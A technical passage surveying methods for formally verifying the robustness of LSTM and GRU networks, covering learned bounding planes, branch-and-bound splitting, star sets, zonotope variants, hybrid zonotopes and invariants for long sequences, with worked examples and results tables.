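With the planes for c1, c2 and h1 unchanged, the flat plane gives a lower bound of −0.10 on the margin h2 − h1, and the steep plane gives −0.12. An equal mix of the two gives −0.07, because the flat plane is too low at x = 1.2 and the steep one at x = −1.2. PROVER learned weights of 0.31 for the flat plane and 0.69 for the steep one, which gives h2 ≥ 0.10u + 0.58c2 − 0.11. It also adjusted the planes for the other quantities, and the reported bound rose from −0.11 to 0.01. This is still loose, since the true minimum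 is about 0.10, but any positive lower bound completes the proof.

PROVER finds the weights by gradient descent. It starts from random weights, computes the bound on the margin by back-substitution, and uses the gradient to adjust all the weights in the direction that raises the bound. It repeats this until the bound is positive, up to 100 times. Each incorrect class needs its own search, because weights that raise the bound for one class may not raise it for another. The bound is sound after every round, so a poor search can only take longer or leave the answer at "unknown".

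Learned weights raised the certified share of handwritten digits from 39% to 89% at ε = 0.013, using a network that reads each digit in four frames through two LSTM layers of 32 units. The gain was much smaller where single planes already worked well. At ε = 0.01, it was 2 percentage points with one layer and 30 points with three (from 65% to 95%). Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the search more weights to adjust.

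The search averaged 14.5 seconds per image for networks with one layer, 29.1 for two and 43.1 for three. Larger disturbances also take longer, because the search needs more rounds before the bound becomes positive.

### Fitting planes to smaller regions

DeepPrism learns weights in the same way, but Lin and colleagues asked whether triangles are the best regions for fitting the candidates. They compared eight ways of dividing the rectangle on a network with two layers of 32 units that reads each digit in four frames. The table gives the percentage of 100 images certified and the reported time at the largest radius.

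| Division | ε = 0.011 | ε = 0.014 | ε = 0.017 | ε = 0.020 | Time at 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 triangles, rising diagonal | 88 | 68 | 44 | 18 | 14.5 s |
| 2 triangles, falling diagonal | 87 | 72 | 39 | 18 | 21.9 s |
| 4 triangles | 90 | 72 | 45 | 20 | 22.1 s |
| 2 rectangles, vertical | 81 | 54 | 23 | 7 | 17.1 s |
| 2 rectangles, horizontal | 95 | 86 | 64 | 28 | 19.5 s |
| 4 rectangles | 97 | 93 | 65 | 54 | 21.7 s |
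| 9 rectangles | 97 | 95 | 71 | 57 | 31.7 s |
| 16 rectangles | 97 | 96 | 76 | 64 | 38.4 s |

At ε = 0.020, four triangles certified 20% of the images and sixteen rectangles certified 64%. Most of that gain came from the change of shape, since four rectangles certified 54% in about the same time as four triangles. Lin and colleagues think rectangles cover the region more evenly.

The times for nine and sixteen rectangles are probably wrong. The six times listed for sixteen rectangles on this network, one per radius tested, are identical to those for four rectangles on a network with 128 units. The times for nine rectangles likewise match those for four rectangles on a three-layer network. At ε = 0.020, sixteen rectangles took 2.3 to 2.6 times as long as four on the five other digit networks. The same ratio here would give 50 to 56 seconds instead of the listed 38.

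The benefit is also by far the largest on this network. On the one-layer network of the same width, four triangles and sixteen rectangles both certified 23% at ε = 0.020. The share rose from 9% to 15% with three layers and from 27% to 38% with one layer of 128 units. The finer division helped more consistently on movie reviews, where at ε = 0.07 it raised the share from 71% to 88% and the time from 99 to 233 seconds. For spoken commands at −100 dB, the share rose from 52% to 67% and the time from 201 to 458 seconds.

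The lower plane for h2 shows one reason why more regions do not always help. The surface curves downwards along both axes there, so a lower plane only has to stay below the four corners. The candidates that leave the smallest gap each touch three corners, and only two such planes fit below the fourth. Sixteen regions would produce the same two planes. An upper plane for the same product can touch the surface at many points, so a finer division does supply new candidates for it.

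How the verifier fits each plane matters less once it combines many of them. DeepPrism's formula certified far more digits than PROVER's when each bound used a single plane, but Lin and colleagues found only a slight difference when both tools combined several. They conclude that the division and the gradient descent reduce the effect of the formula. They also report in their appendix that DeepPrism's lead on the digits grows at larger radii.

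### Splitting the problem into cases

When the bounds fail to prove the property, branch-and-bound splits the problem into two cases by dividing either the input box or the range of one quantity inside the network. The verifier then bounds each case separately. It drops the cases it can prove and splits the others again, stopping when no cases remain, when it finds a counterexample, or when time runs out.

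*Closing the Loop* (2026), a work on control systems with neural networks, points out that splitting on a value inside the network may not tighten linear bounds directly, because back-substitution does not pass on the condition that defines each case. The ReLU network with two inputs has this problem at ε = 0.25. In the case where z = x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the margin is x₁ + x₂, and its minimum over the whole box is 0.30. But that minimum occurs at (0.25, 0.05), where z is 0.20, so the input does not belong to this case.

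The method β-CROWN adds a multiple of the condition to the bound. Since z is never positive in this case, adding βz with β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so the result is still a sound lower bound:

```
d ≥ x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂)

β = 0:   d ≥ x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.30
β = 1:   d ≥ 2x₁ ≥ 0.50
```

The second bound is the exact minimum for the case. β-CROWN tunes β by gradient descent together with the slopes of the bounding lines.

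The main obstacle for an LSTM is the number of cases, which can double with every quantity the verifier splits. A 32-unit LSTM that reads seven frames has 864 gate and candidate inputs that affect its output, 96 at the first step and 128 at each later one. A verifier that could bound a million cases per second would finish 300 million, or about 2²⁸, in 300 seconds. That is enough to cover every combination when 28 of the 864 inputs are each split in two, and doubling the verifier's speed would allow one more.

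Splitting also removes only part of the error at the chosen place, because halving the range of a sigmoid or tanh reduces its gap to about a quarter. If all 864 functions contributed equally to the final error, splitting 28 of them would remove about 2% of it. They contribute unequally, so the result depends heavily on which quantities the verifier splits.

### How GenBaB chooses a split

Shi and colleagues built GenBaB, now part of α,β-CROWN, to apply branch-and-bound to networks with any kind of nonlinear operation. In an LSTM, it can split the input to a gate or to the candidate, the value of a gate, or an entry of the cell state.

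GenBaB cuts a range at the point that leaves the least area between the bounding lines. For a quantity that feeds two operations, such as the cell state, it adds up the areas for both. Finding the best point at every split would take too long, so GenBaB computes the points in advance for a grid of possible ranges between −5 and 5 and looks up the closest entry during the proof. If the table has no usable entry, it cuts the range in the middle. Filling the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but the same table works for every input to that network.

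To decide which quantity to split, GenBaB estimates how much each option would raise the final bound. Computing the new bound exactly for every option would be too slow, so the tool updates only the operations directly after the split quantity. It then replaces that quantity with linear bounds it saved during the first attempt. Those bounds are in terms of the network's inputs, which lets the tool skip all the layers or time steps between the inputs and the split quantity.

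In tests on feedforward networks, the choice of which quantity to cut mattered much more than the choice of where to cut it. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 neurons, replacing an older rule designed for ReLU networks with GenBaB's estimate raised the number of inputs proved from 34 to 57. Cutting at the optimised points instead of the middle added one more. It added at most one on each of the six networks that used sigmoid or tanh, the activation functions in an LSTM. Shi and colleagues did not run this comparison on LSTMs.

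GenBaB splits only after α,β-CROWN has tried to prove the property by tuning its bounds. For a product xy, the tool gets two lower planes from simple inequalities:

```
(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0   gives   xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y
(u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0   gives   xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y
```

It then uses gradient descent to learn a weighted average of the two, as PROVER does with its five candidates, but without sampling or linear programs. The table shows for how many inputs each method proved the property. The first network is the seven-frame digit classifier from PROVER's tests, with ε = 0.01. The other two classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, each split into four patches, with ε = 1/255. For those two, Shi and colleagues kept only photographs that simple linear bounds could not certify and for which an attack found no counterexample.

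| Method | Digits, 32 units | Photographs, 32 units | Photographs, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROVER, learned weights | 63 | 8 | 3 |
| α,β-CROWN, tuning only | 82 | 16 | 9 |
| GenBaB, tuning and splitting | 84 | 20 | 14 |
| Attack found no counterexample | 98 | 100 | 100 |

On the digits, tuning alone proved the property for 19 more images than PROVER did, and splitting added only two more. The gain over PROVER is surprising because α,β-CROWN encloses the sigmoid, the tanh and their product separately, which Du and colleagues had found gives looser bounds than enclosing them together. Tuning more of the bounds seems to have outweighed that disadvantage.

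Splitting helped other architectures much more. On a small vision transformer, it raised the number of inputs proved from 1 to 49, out of the 67 that an attack could not break. The tests do not establish why, but a few splits probably remove little of the error in an LSTM's bounds because that error comes from many curved operations and time steps.

### Choosing time steps with SHAP scores

GenBaB saves time by keeping the computed ranges of all other quantities fixed after a split. A split at the first step therefore does not shrink the rectangles at later steps, although a smaller early error would shrink all of them if they were recomputed. Lin and Hong (2026) recompute every later step after each split, which takes more computation per case but lets an early improvement tighten the later ranges.

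The method chooses what to split using SHAP scores, which divide a network's output among the quantities that contributed to it. It scores each hidden neuron at each time step by its contribution to the correct class. Among those whose input range contains zero, it keeps the five with the highest scores and splits them in time order, making at most 31 splits. The scores only guide the search, so a misleading score can't make a proof unsound.

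Most of the tests used plain recurrent networks with ReLU or tanh units and no gates. The networks processed photographs as sequences of 8 to 32 steps and pen strokes as sequences of 30 to 45. The verifier raised the radius ε in steps of 0.001 until the bounds failed to prove the property, then tried splitting at that radius. An input counts as recovered if splitting succeeds, so a recovery may increase the certified radius by only 0.001.

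A fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the error as the sequence gets longer. On photographs processed by 64 tanh units, splitting recovered 30 of 50 cases at 8 steps but only 4 of 50 at 32 steps. With ReLU units, the number fell from 32 to 12. On pen strokes processed by 128 tanh units, splitting recovered none at 35 or 40 steps.

Lin and Hong also tested small LSTMs on handwritten digits, cutting each range at the point that minimises the area between the bounding lines, as GenBaB does, instead of at zero. The table shows how many of the inputs that failed at some radius were recovered.

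| Steps | LSTM with 8 units | LSTM with 32 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 of 40 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 38 of 49 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 23 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Splitting always increased the running time, and most of the extra time was spent bounding the cases. Tanh networks took longer than ReLU networks because each case needs new bounding lines. Computing the SHAP scores took more time for longer sequences, but the method does this only once per input.

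The rule of considering only ranges that contain zero for splitting comes from ReLU networks and suits an LSTM less well. If the input to a tanh lies in [−0.5, 0.5], two parallel lines can enclose the curve with a gap of 0.03. Over [0.5, 1.5], which is just as wide, the gap is 0.08. The rule would split the first range but not the second, even though the second has the larger error.

### What each remedy can recover

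Learned weights recover precision that the verifier lost by choosing a plane that did not suit the property. However, a weighted average of planes is itself a plane, so it cannot do better than the best single plane over the same rectangle. Fitting more candidates only brings the average closer to that limit.

The earlier product of a gate σ(−2x) and a candidate tanh(2x), with x in [0, 1], has such a limit. Its true maximum is 0.207, but no single plane over the full rectangle can give an upper bound below about 0.261. The corners alone rule out only bounds below 0.241. At x = 0.4, the gate's input is −0.8 and the candidate's is 0.8. This point is 60% of the way along the straight line from (−2, 0), where the product is 0, to (0, 1.333), where it is 0.435. Any plane above the surface therefore has a height of at least 0.6 × 0.435 = 0.261 there. Splitting x at 0.5 replaces the rectangle with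 two smaller ones, and a suitable plane over each lowers the bound to about 0.213. Splitting can therefore recover precision that no choice of weights can, and further splits would bring the bound closer to 0.207.

In practice, an LSTM has too many places to split for this advantage to matter much, so it makes sense to tune the bounds first and split only when the remaining gap is small. If the lower bound on the margin is −0.02, a few well-chosen splits may be enough. If the computed ranges have grown so wide that the hidden state can be almost anything between −1 and 1, neither tuning nor splitting is likely to help. Shi and colleagues saw something similar on two feedforward networks, where splitting did not prove the property for any additional inputs. They attribute this to initial bounds that were too loose.

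## Passing star sets and hybrid zonotopes through LSTM cells

Back-substitution bounds one quantity at a time, so a verifier has to repeat it for every wrong class. Other methods compute one set that encloses all the outputs. This set bounds every score difference, and it also has uses that a list of bounds does not.

The simplest way to use the output set is to plot two of its coordinates alongside a few hundred sampled outputs. The empty space between the samples and the set's boundary gives an idea of how loose the enclosure is. The set also helps when a requirement involves several outputs at once, because the verifier can intersect it with the unsafe region and check whether the intersection is empty.

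If the network controls a machine, the verifier can also pass the set of possible commands through a model of that machine. A linear model computes the next state as Ax + Bu, where x is the current state and u is the command. Star sets and hybrid zonotopes both handle this map exactly, as long as the verifier keeps x and u in one joint set. *StarV* (Tran, Choi et al., 2025) presents a tool of the same name that combines networks with linear models of the machines they control. The tool's method for checking requirements over time assumes a feedforward controller, and the paper leaves recurrent networks to future work.

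### Enclosing sigmoid and tanh with tangents and chords

Researchers first used star sets to analyze ReLU networks, both feedforward and recurrent. *Reachability Analysis of Sigmoidal Neural Networks* (Choi, Ivashchenko and colleagues, 2023) extended them to feedforward networks with sigmoid or tanh units by enclosing each activation curve between tangents and chords.

Over [0, 1], tanh curves downwards, so the chord between its end points lies below it and every tangent lies above it. The star set keeps the chord and the tangents at both ends:

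```
y ≥ 0.762x             chord
y ≤ x                  tangent at 0
y ≤ 0.420x + 0.342     tangent at 1
```

The tangents and the chord form a triangle with an area of 0.070, compared with 0.082 for the strip between two parallel lines. For negative inputs the curve bends the other way, so the tangents lie below it and the chord above.

If the range contains zero, the curve bends both ways and the method uses four lines. Over [−1, 1] they are:

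```
y ≤ 0.42x + 0.342      y ≥ 0.42x − 0.342
y ≤ 0.85x + 0.088      y ≥ 0.85x − 0.088
```

The slope of 0.42 is the smallest slope of the curve in the range. The steeper upper line starts at the left end of the curve and runs to the point where the flatter upper line crosses the tangent at zero. The steeper lower line is its mirror image. With only the two flatter lines, the enclosed area is 1.37. Adding the two steeper lines reduces it to 0.28.

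Choi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small network that has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1:

```
p  =  0.2a + 0.8b              q  = −0.1a + 0.4b
y₁ =  0.3·tanh(p) − 0.4·tanh(q)
y₂ = −0.1·tanh(p) − 0.8·tanh(q)
```

Back-substitution with the flatter lines bounds y₁ within ±0.21. The star set narrows this to ±0.15, and the true range is about ±0.12, so the extra lines remove roughly 70% of the excess width. For y₂, both methods give ±0.43, which is close to the true range.

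For the same network, intersecting the star set with an unsafe region can prove safety when the separate output ranges cannot. Suppose the outputs are unsafe when y₁ is above 0.1 and y₂ is above 0.3. The separate ranges allow this combination, but in the star set y₁ can reach only about 0.086 when y₂ is at least 0.3, so the set does not touch the unsafe region and the network is safe. A verifier that bounds one expression at a time could reach the same conclusion by bounding y₁ + 0.25y₂, but it would first have to find that expression.

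Solving the linear programs takes time, so Choi and colleagues also built "relaxed" stars, which find the range of each neuron's input by back-substitution instead. RStar4 keeps up to four lines per neuron, RStar2 keeps two, and RStar0 keeps only the smallest and largest values. The table gives the time in seconds for 100 images of handwritten digits, with tanh networks and ε = 0.01.

| Hidden neurons | Star set | RStar4 | RStar2 | RStar0 | DeepPoly |
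|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,960 | 26 | 13 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| 900 | over 5 hours | 369 | 215 | 7.0 | 75 |
| 1,600 | over 5 hours | 2,490 | 1,453 | 23 | 243 |

When the star set method finished, it certified the most images, up to 17% more than RStar4 on the digits and up to 1% more on colour photographs. RStar4 certified up to 40% more than DeepPoly, but part of that gap may be due to a bug in DeepPoly. Choi and colleagues suspect one because DeepPoly certified fewer images than RStar0 on some of the photograph networks, even though RStar0 should be the looser method.

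The linear programs also caused numerical problems. In deep layers many neurons saturate, so their upper limits cluster near 1 and their lower limits near −1. Rounding errors then sometimes made the solver report that no point satisfied all the constraints. For the digits, Choi and colleagues had to switch from Gurobi to a slower MATLAB solver. A verifier must treat such a result as a failure, because an empty set overlaps no unsafe region and would seem to prove every property. The same problem could well occur in LSTMs, whose gates often saturate.

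### Star sets for LSTM and GRU layers

*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (Pal and Johnson, 2023) applies star sets to LSTMs that classify sound and to networks that combine an LSTM with convolutional layers. StarV handles LSTM and GRU layers with a variant of star sets called SparseStar.

Tran and colleagues enclose a gate product, such as σ(x)·tanh(y), by treating it as one surface in three dimensions instead of enclosing the sigmoid, the tanh and their product one after another. A star set can bound this surface with any number of planes, whereas back-substitution can use only one plane above and one below at a time, though each can be a mixture of several.

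The two-unit cell from PROVER's tests shows how much this helps. Used separately, its flat and steep lower planes for h2 gave bounds of −0.10 and −0.12 on the margin. A star set can require h2 to lie above both planes. With the other planes unchanged, a linear program then gives a bound of −0.07. By linear programming duality, this is no better than the bound from the best mixture of the two planes, whose weights are contained in the solver's optimal solution. For a single margin, extra planes in a star set therefore give about the same precision as well-tuned weights in back-substitution. However, the star set keeps all the planes for later questions, so it doesn't need a new search for weights for each class.

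Memory is a problem because the set grows at every step. For an LSTM with 32 state entries and ten inputs, run for ten steps from a zero state, the final star has 1,028 variables if each input and each gate product has its own. Bounding each of the 928 products with one plane above and one below gives 1,856 constraints. A full matrix of these constraints has about 1.9 million entries, most of them zero. The constraint for a product at step t involves the 32 entries of hₜ₋₁, the ten new inputs, the product itself and at most two variables for the cell state, so no row has more than 45 nonzero entries.

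SparseStar stores only the nonzero entries, column by column. It also removes basis vectors that depend on others. In Choi and colleagues' example, the output of each tanh becomes a new variable, so the basis vectors of the two original inputs are zero from then on. These inputs still appear in the constraints, but storing zero vectors for them wastes memory. Tran and colleagues give memory figures only for the related format they use for images. On one image classifier, that format needed at most 39 megabytes, compared with 590 for ordinary star sets.

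To reduce the set further, the user can remove variables according to their depth, which reflects how far back in the computation they arose. This loses precision because old variables link newer ones. Suppose α₂ and α₃ both lie within 0.05 of an older variable α₁, which ranges over [−1, 1], so their difference is at most 0.1. If the verifier deletes α₁ and every constraint that contains it, α₂ and α₃ can vary independently over [−1.05, 1.05], and their difference can reach 2.1. Eliminating α₁ exactly would keep the limit of 0.1, but eliminating many variables this way can make the number of constraints grow very quickly.

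The other choice is how to find the ranges that determine each enclosure. For the LSTM with 32 entries, computing exact ranges over ten steps requires solving nearly 3,000 linear programs, and the later ones have up to a thousand variables. SparseStar can avoid these programs by using the same kind of quick estimate that star sets use for ReLU networks.

Tran and colleagues tested these options on an LSTM and a GRU that classify handwritten digits, and compared them with POPQORN and auto_LiRPA, the library that computes linear bounds for α,β-CROWN. SparseStar with linear programs proved the most cases on both networks. auto_LiRPA matched it at small perturbation radii but proved fewer as the radius grew. Of the SparseStar settings, combining quick estimates with removing variables by depth proved the fewest cases. On the LSTM at ε = 0.025, quick estimates still proved more cases than auto_LiRPA.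 POPQORN gave the loosest bounds.

The attacker in these tests could change only the first two time steps. Inputs are fixed from the third step on, so the set gains no new input variables, but the verifier must still enclose the gate products because the state remains uncertain. This task is much easier than PROVER's tests, where the attacker could disturb every frame. The results support using linear programs when only the first few inputs are uncertain, but they do not establish how SparseStar would perform when the input at every step is uncertain.

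StarV can also calculate the probability that a network enters an unsafe region when its inputs follow a truncated normal distribution. This works only for piecewise-linear activation functions, which excludes LSTMs with sigmoid and tanh.

### Rewriting the GRU update

A GRU has one state vector, h, and no separate cell state. It uses a reset gate r, an update gate z and a candidate n:

```
rₜ = σ(W_r [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_r)
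zₜ = σ(W_z [hₜ₋₁, xₜ] + b_z)
nₜ = tanh(W_x xₜ + b_x + rₜ ⊙ (W_h hₜ₋₁ + b_h))
hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ + zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁
```

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of the candidate and the old state, so if the state starts at zero, every entry stays between −1 and 1. A GRU therefore avoids the growth of the cell state c that makes long LSTM runs hard to analyse.

The formula for hₜ contains the update gate twice. If a verifier encloses the two products separately, it allows the gate to be high in one and low in the other. Collecting the terms leaves a single product:

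```
hₜ = nₜ + zₜ ⊙ (hₜ₋₁ − nₜ)
```

Suppose the candidate is 0.4, the old state is 0.5 and the gate lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The new state then lies between 0.42 and 0.48. Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives [0.08, 0.32] for the candidate's product and [0.10, 0.40] for the old state's, which add up to [0.18, 0.72]. Interval arithmetic on the rewritten formula gives the exact range, [0.42, 0.48].

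The rewritten formula tightens linear bounds by the same factor in this case. Enclosing the sigmoid between parallel lines leaves a gap of 0.034. The original formula adds 0.4 and 0.5 times this gap, or 0.030. The rewritten one multiplies the gap by the difference between the old state and the candidate, which gives 0.0034. The errors in the two original products have opposite signs and would mostly cancel, but enclosing the products separately loses this cancellation.

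The gain is smaller when the candidate and the old state also vary, because the candidate appears twice in the rewritten formula. If n lies in [0.3, 0.5] and h in [0.4, 0.6], with the same gate range, the true range of the new state is [0.32, 0.58]. Interval arithmetic gives [0.14, 0.88] for the original formula and [0.22, 0.74] for the rewritten one. Star sets and zonotopes lose less precision here because they can represent both uses of n as the same variable.

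Rewriting also reduces the number of surfaces to enclose. The original form has three products per state entry, one with the reset gate and two with the update gate. The rewritten form has two products and a separate tanh for the candidate. For 32 units, this replaces 32 surfaces with 32 curves at every step.

### Intersecting a zonotope with a box

Zonotopes take much less computation than star sets because finding a range requires only adding up absolute values. But they cannot store the fact that a tanh output never exceeds 1. If the input to a tanh lies in [−3, 3], the closest pair of parallel lines along its chord is

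```
0.332x − 0.436  ≤  tanh(x)  ≤  0.332x + 0.436
```

At x = 3, the upper line reaches 1.43. A zonotope built from these lines therefore gives the output a range of ±1.43, although the true range is ±0.995. The next operation starts from this inflated range.

Zhang and colleagues address this in their tool RNN-Guard with a set called an InterZono, the intersection of two zonotopes. The main zonotope carries the linear relations between quantities. The supporting zonotope records the range of each quantity and is a plain box immediately after a nonlinear operation. The verifier computes each quantity's range from both zonotopes and keeps the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit.

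In the example, the box restores the range of ±0.995. If the network applies another tanh to this value, the gap between the new parallel lines is 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the inflated range. The box preserves no relations between quantities, but its narrower ranges make the main zonotope tighter at the next step.

The verifier computes the limits of the box for a gate product σ(x)·tanh(y) from the ends of the ranges of x and y. The product always increases with y, so its minimum occurs at the smallest y and its maximum at the largest. Whether it increases with x depends on the sign of tanh(y), so the verifier tries both ends of the range of x, taking the smaller result for the minimum and the larger for the maximum. RNN-Guard uses Cert-RNN's formulas for the main zonotope but applies them to the tighter ranges.

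Zhang and colleagues proved that an InterZono is never looser than the zonotope enclosure it starts from and takes the same order of computing time. They tested it on reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp, letting the attacker change the vector of every word. The table gives the certified percentage.

| Network | Rotten Tomatoes, zonotope | Rotten Tomatoes, InterZono | Yelp, zonotope | Yelp, InterZono |
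|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 6.8 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 27.4 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 5.8 | 10.6 | 14.3 | 22.6 |
| GRU, 32 units | 17.4 | 17.8 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
| GRU, 64 units | 17.1 | 18.2 | 28.8 | 29.4 |

The box roughly doubled the certified share for the smaller LSTM on Rotten Tomatoes but added at most about one percentage point for any GRU. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of nonlinear functions in an LSTM. The cell state may also contribute, because an LSTM applies tanh to c, whose range can be wide, and parallel-line bounds are loosest over wide ranges.

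On Yelp, the InterZono took between 12% and 21% longer than the zonotope. The times for Rotten Tomatoes are doubtful. They all lie between 73.5 and 74.5 seconds, for both LSTMs and GRUs, and each nearly equals its network's accuracy in percent, which suggests a copying error.

Parallel planes still limit RNN-Guard, even with the box, and it performed worse than PROVER throughout the DeepPrism tests. It may be more useful for training. Zhang and colleagues computed the output set for each training example and adjusted the weights to reduce both the ordinary loss and the worst loss within that set. The table shows the effect on the 32-unit LSTM for Rotten Tomatoes at ε = 0.03.

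| | Ordinary training | Training with RNN-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Inputs that withstood an attack | 44.7% | 67.6% |
| Certified share | 0.4% | 65.3% |
| Time per pass through the training data | 9.4 s | 3,487 s |

For the ordinary network, the share of robust inputs could be between 0.4% and 44.7%. For the one trained with RNN-Guard, it is between 65.3% and 67.6%. RNN-Guard therefore made the network more robust and much easier to verify. The drawbacks were far greater on the larger Yelp dataset, where the accuracy of the same kind of network fell from 79.8% to 72.4% and each pass took almost 13 hours instead of 140 seconds.

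### Breaking an LSTM cell into functions of one variable

Zonotopes and star sets are convex, which means they contain the straight line between any two of their points. They must therefore fill in any hollow in the true set. A hybrid zonotope is a union of flat-sided pieces, so it can follow a bent shape.

Glunt and colleagues were the first to enclose an LSTM in a hybrid zonotope. The number of pieces needed to cover a function grows exponentially with its number of variables. Their software avoids this by rewriting the function as a sequence of sums and functions of one variable. The sums need no enclosure, and each one-variable function needs pieces along only one axis.

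Multiplication does not seem to fit this scheme, but an identity turns it into two squares:

```
p·q = ( (p + q)² − (p − q)² ) / 4
```

If the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is −0.4, their sum is 0.1 and their difference is 0.9. The squares of the sum and difference are 0.01 and 0.81, and (0.01 − 0.81)/4 gives −0.2, the product of the gate and the candidate.

The identity reduces the number of pieces needed. If p lies in [0, 1] and q in [−1, 1], then p + q and p − q both lie in [−1, 2]. Cutting that range into ten pieces for each, 20 in all, encloses their squares with a gap of 0.0225 and the product pq with a gap of about 0.011. Dividing the rectangle of p and q directly, and bounding pq over each part with the standard planes for a product, would take at least 89 smaller rectangles for the same gap. The 20 pieces can still combine in up to 100 ways, but the hybrid zonotope does not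 have to list the combinations.

For each unit of an LSTM, the decomposition proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the four gate and candidate inputs, which are affine, and apply three sigmoids and a tanh to them.
2. Add and subtract the input gate and the candidate, square both results, and combine the squares to get their product.
3. Add the forget gate times the old cell state to obtain the new cell state, and apply tanh to it.
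4. Use the same identity to multiply this result by the output gate, which gives the hidden state.

This makes nine curves per unit: three sigmoids, two tanhs and four squares.

The software derives such sequences automatically. It converts a formula into a form in which every operator follows its operands, then defines one intermediate quantity per operation. It can also merge a chain of functions of a single variable, such as cos(sin(x)), into one curve. This can reduce the number of approximations, but it did not for the LSTM. The LSTM's full decomposition has more than 100 quantities even with five units, so deriving it by hand would be laborious.

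Glunt and colleagues trained that five-unit LSTM to predict the next value of a noisy sine wave with a period of 200 steps. After the network had processed the first 800 points, they computed a hybrid zonotope containing every possible pair of next input and output, for inputs in [−1.14, 1.14]. It has 8,841 continuous variables, 4,295 binary variables and 4,615 equations.

The binary variables allow 2⁴²⁹⁵ combinations, but only 681 satisfy the equations. The number is small because the whole set depends on one input. As this input moves across its range, the combination changes only when one of the curves passes from one piece to the next. The 681 resulting pieces of the set average about 0.003 wide along the input axis, narrow enough for the set to follow the network's response closely.

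### From a fixed state to a set of states

That result covers a single step, and two choices made it easier than a typical verification problem. The network used a "hard" sigmoid for its gates, which replaces the curve with three straight segments:

```
0                  if x < −2.5
0.2x + 0.5         if −2.5 ≤ x ≤ 2.5
1                  if x > 2.5
```

A hybrid zonotope can represent this function exactly. With the ordinary sigmoid, the 15 gates of the five units would need approximations as well.

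The state before the step was also a fixed pair of vectors, h and c, computed from the first 800 points. The product of the forget gate and the old cell state carries the memory forward and is the most troublesome product in an LSTM. With c fixed, it was a variable times a known number, which is affine, so it needed no enclosure.

At the next step, h and c are sets, so the product of the forget gate f and c also requires the identity. This adds two squares per unit and raises the number of curves from 45 to 55. The new squares may also need more pieces than the others, because c is not confined to [−1, 1]. If c ranges over [−5, 5], then f + c and f − c each range over [−5, 6], and covering that range with pieces of the same width as before takes 37 pieces per square instead of ten.

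The number of valid combinations could grow much faster when a step starts from an uncertain state, because the step then has 11 uncertain inputs (five entries of h, five of c and the new input x) instead of one. The curves' breakpoints cut an 11-dimensional region into many more parts than a line, because different curves change pieces along different directions. The relation between h and c rules out some of these parts, but how many remain depends on the network. Glunt and colleagues did not test this case.

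To record how each state arose, the set also has to keep the variables from earlier steps. Even if every step needed no more variables than the analysed step, ten steps would take about 88,000 continuous and 43,000 binary variables for five units. Finding the range of an output would then mean solving a mixed-integer program of that size.

One way to limit this growth is to cap the number of two-valued variables in the sets. Zhang and Xu do this for ReLU networks, and a similar cap might work for the pieces of a tanh or a square. Dividing each curve into fewer pieces would also help, but it would leave wider gaps. Or the verifier could enclose the states reached at each step in a single star set before continuing. That would remove the two-valued variables, but it would also fill in the hollows they were meant to represent.

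## Long sequences and guarantees without a time limit

A controller may run for months and receive a new measurement every few seconds. Methods that follow an LSTM step by step can't cover such a run, because their sets or formulas grow with every step. A guarantee without a time limit needs an invariant, which is a set of states that the network cannot leave. The analyst only has to check a single step to establish one. If every state in the set, combined with every permitted input, leads to a state in the set, the network stays in the set for any number of steps.

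### An invariant from the forget gate

The simplest invariant for an LSTM is the limit on the cell state derived earlier. If the forget gate never exceeds some value φ below 1, an entry of c whose magnitude is at most 1/(1 − φ) stays within that limit. If the sum inside the forget gate's sigmoid is at most z, φ can be set to σ(z), and the limit equals 1 + eᶻ. For z = 2, φ is about 0.881 and the limit is about 8.4. A finite z always exists because the inputs are bounded and every entry of h lies between −1 and 1.

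This invariant is sound but seldom useful. The bound grows exponentially with z, and z is large in a wide network. With 32 recurrent weights of size 0.25, the hidden state alone can contribute 8 to the sum, which gives a bound of about 2,980. Even a bound of 8.4 does not usefully narrow the range of h, since tanh(8.4) is almost exactly 1. The invariant also covers every permitted input sequence, so it cannot show that the network classifies a particular recording correctly.

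Yoshihara and colleagues prove a tighter version. Let F, I and O be the largest values that the forget, input and output gates can take, and G the largest magnitude of the candidate. Then

```
|c| ≤ C = I·G / (1 − F)
|h| ≤ H = O·tanh(C)
```

Because H is smaller than 1, the analyst can recompute F, I, O and G with this smaller range for h, which gives a smaller C and H. The analyst can then repeat this step, and each round gives another invariant inside the previous one.

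A one-unit LSTM shows the effect. Suppose the sums inside its gates and candidate are at most

```
forget gate    1.7 + 0.3H          output gate    0.2H
input gate     0.3H                candidate      0.1 + 0.2H
```

With H = 1, the forget gate's sum is at most 2, so the simple invariant gives 8.4.

| Times recomputed | Bound on the size of c | Bound on the size of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 0.49 |
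| 1 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Many | 0.53 | 0.25 |

If the network's output is 2h, it stays between −0.5 and 0.5 forever. Such a limit can be enough for a model of a physical process, where an engineer may want to know that a predicted water level always stays within the tank. In the network with 32 recurrent weights of 0.25, H would remain close to 1 if the other gates had similar weights, so recomputing would change little.

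### Bounds that grow with time

In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020) automatically search for invariants in recurrent networks with ReLU units. They illustrate the method with a single unit, vₜ = ReLU(vₜ₋₁ + xₜ), which starts at zero and receives inputs between −3 and 3. The task is to prove that the unit's value stays below 16 for five steps.

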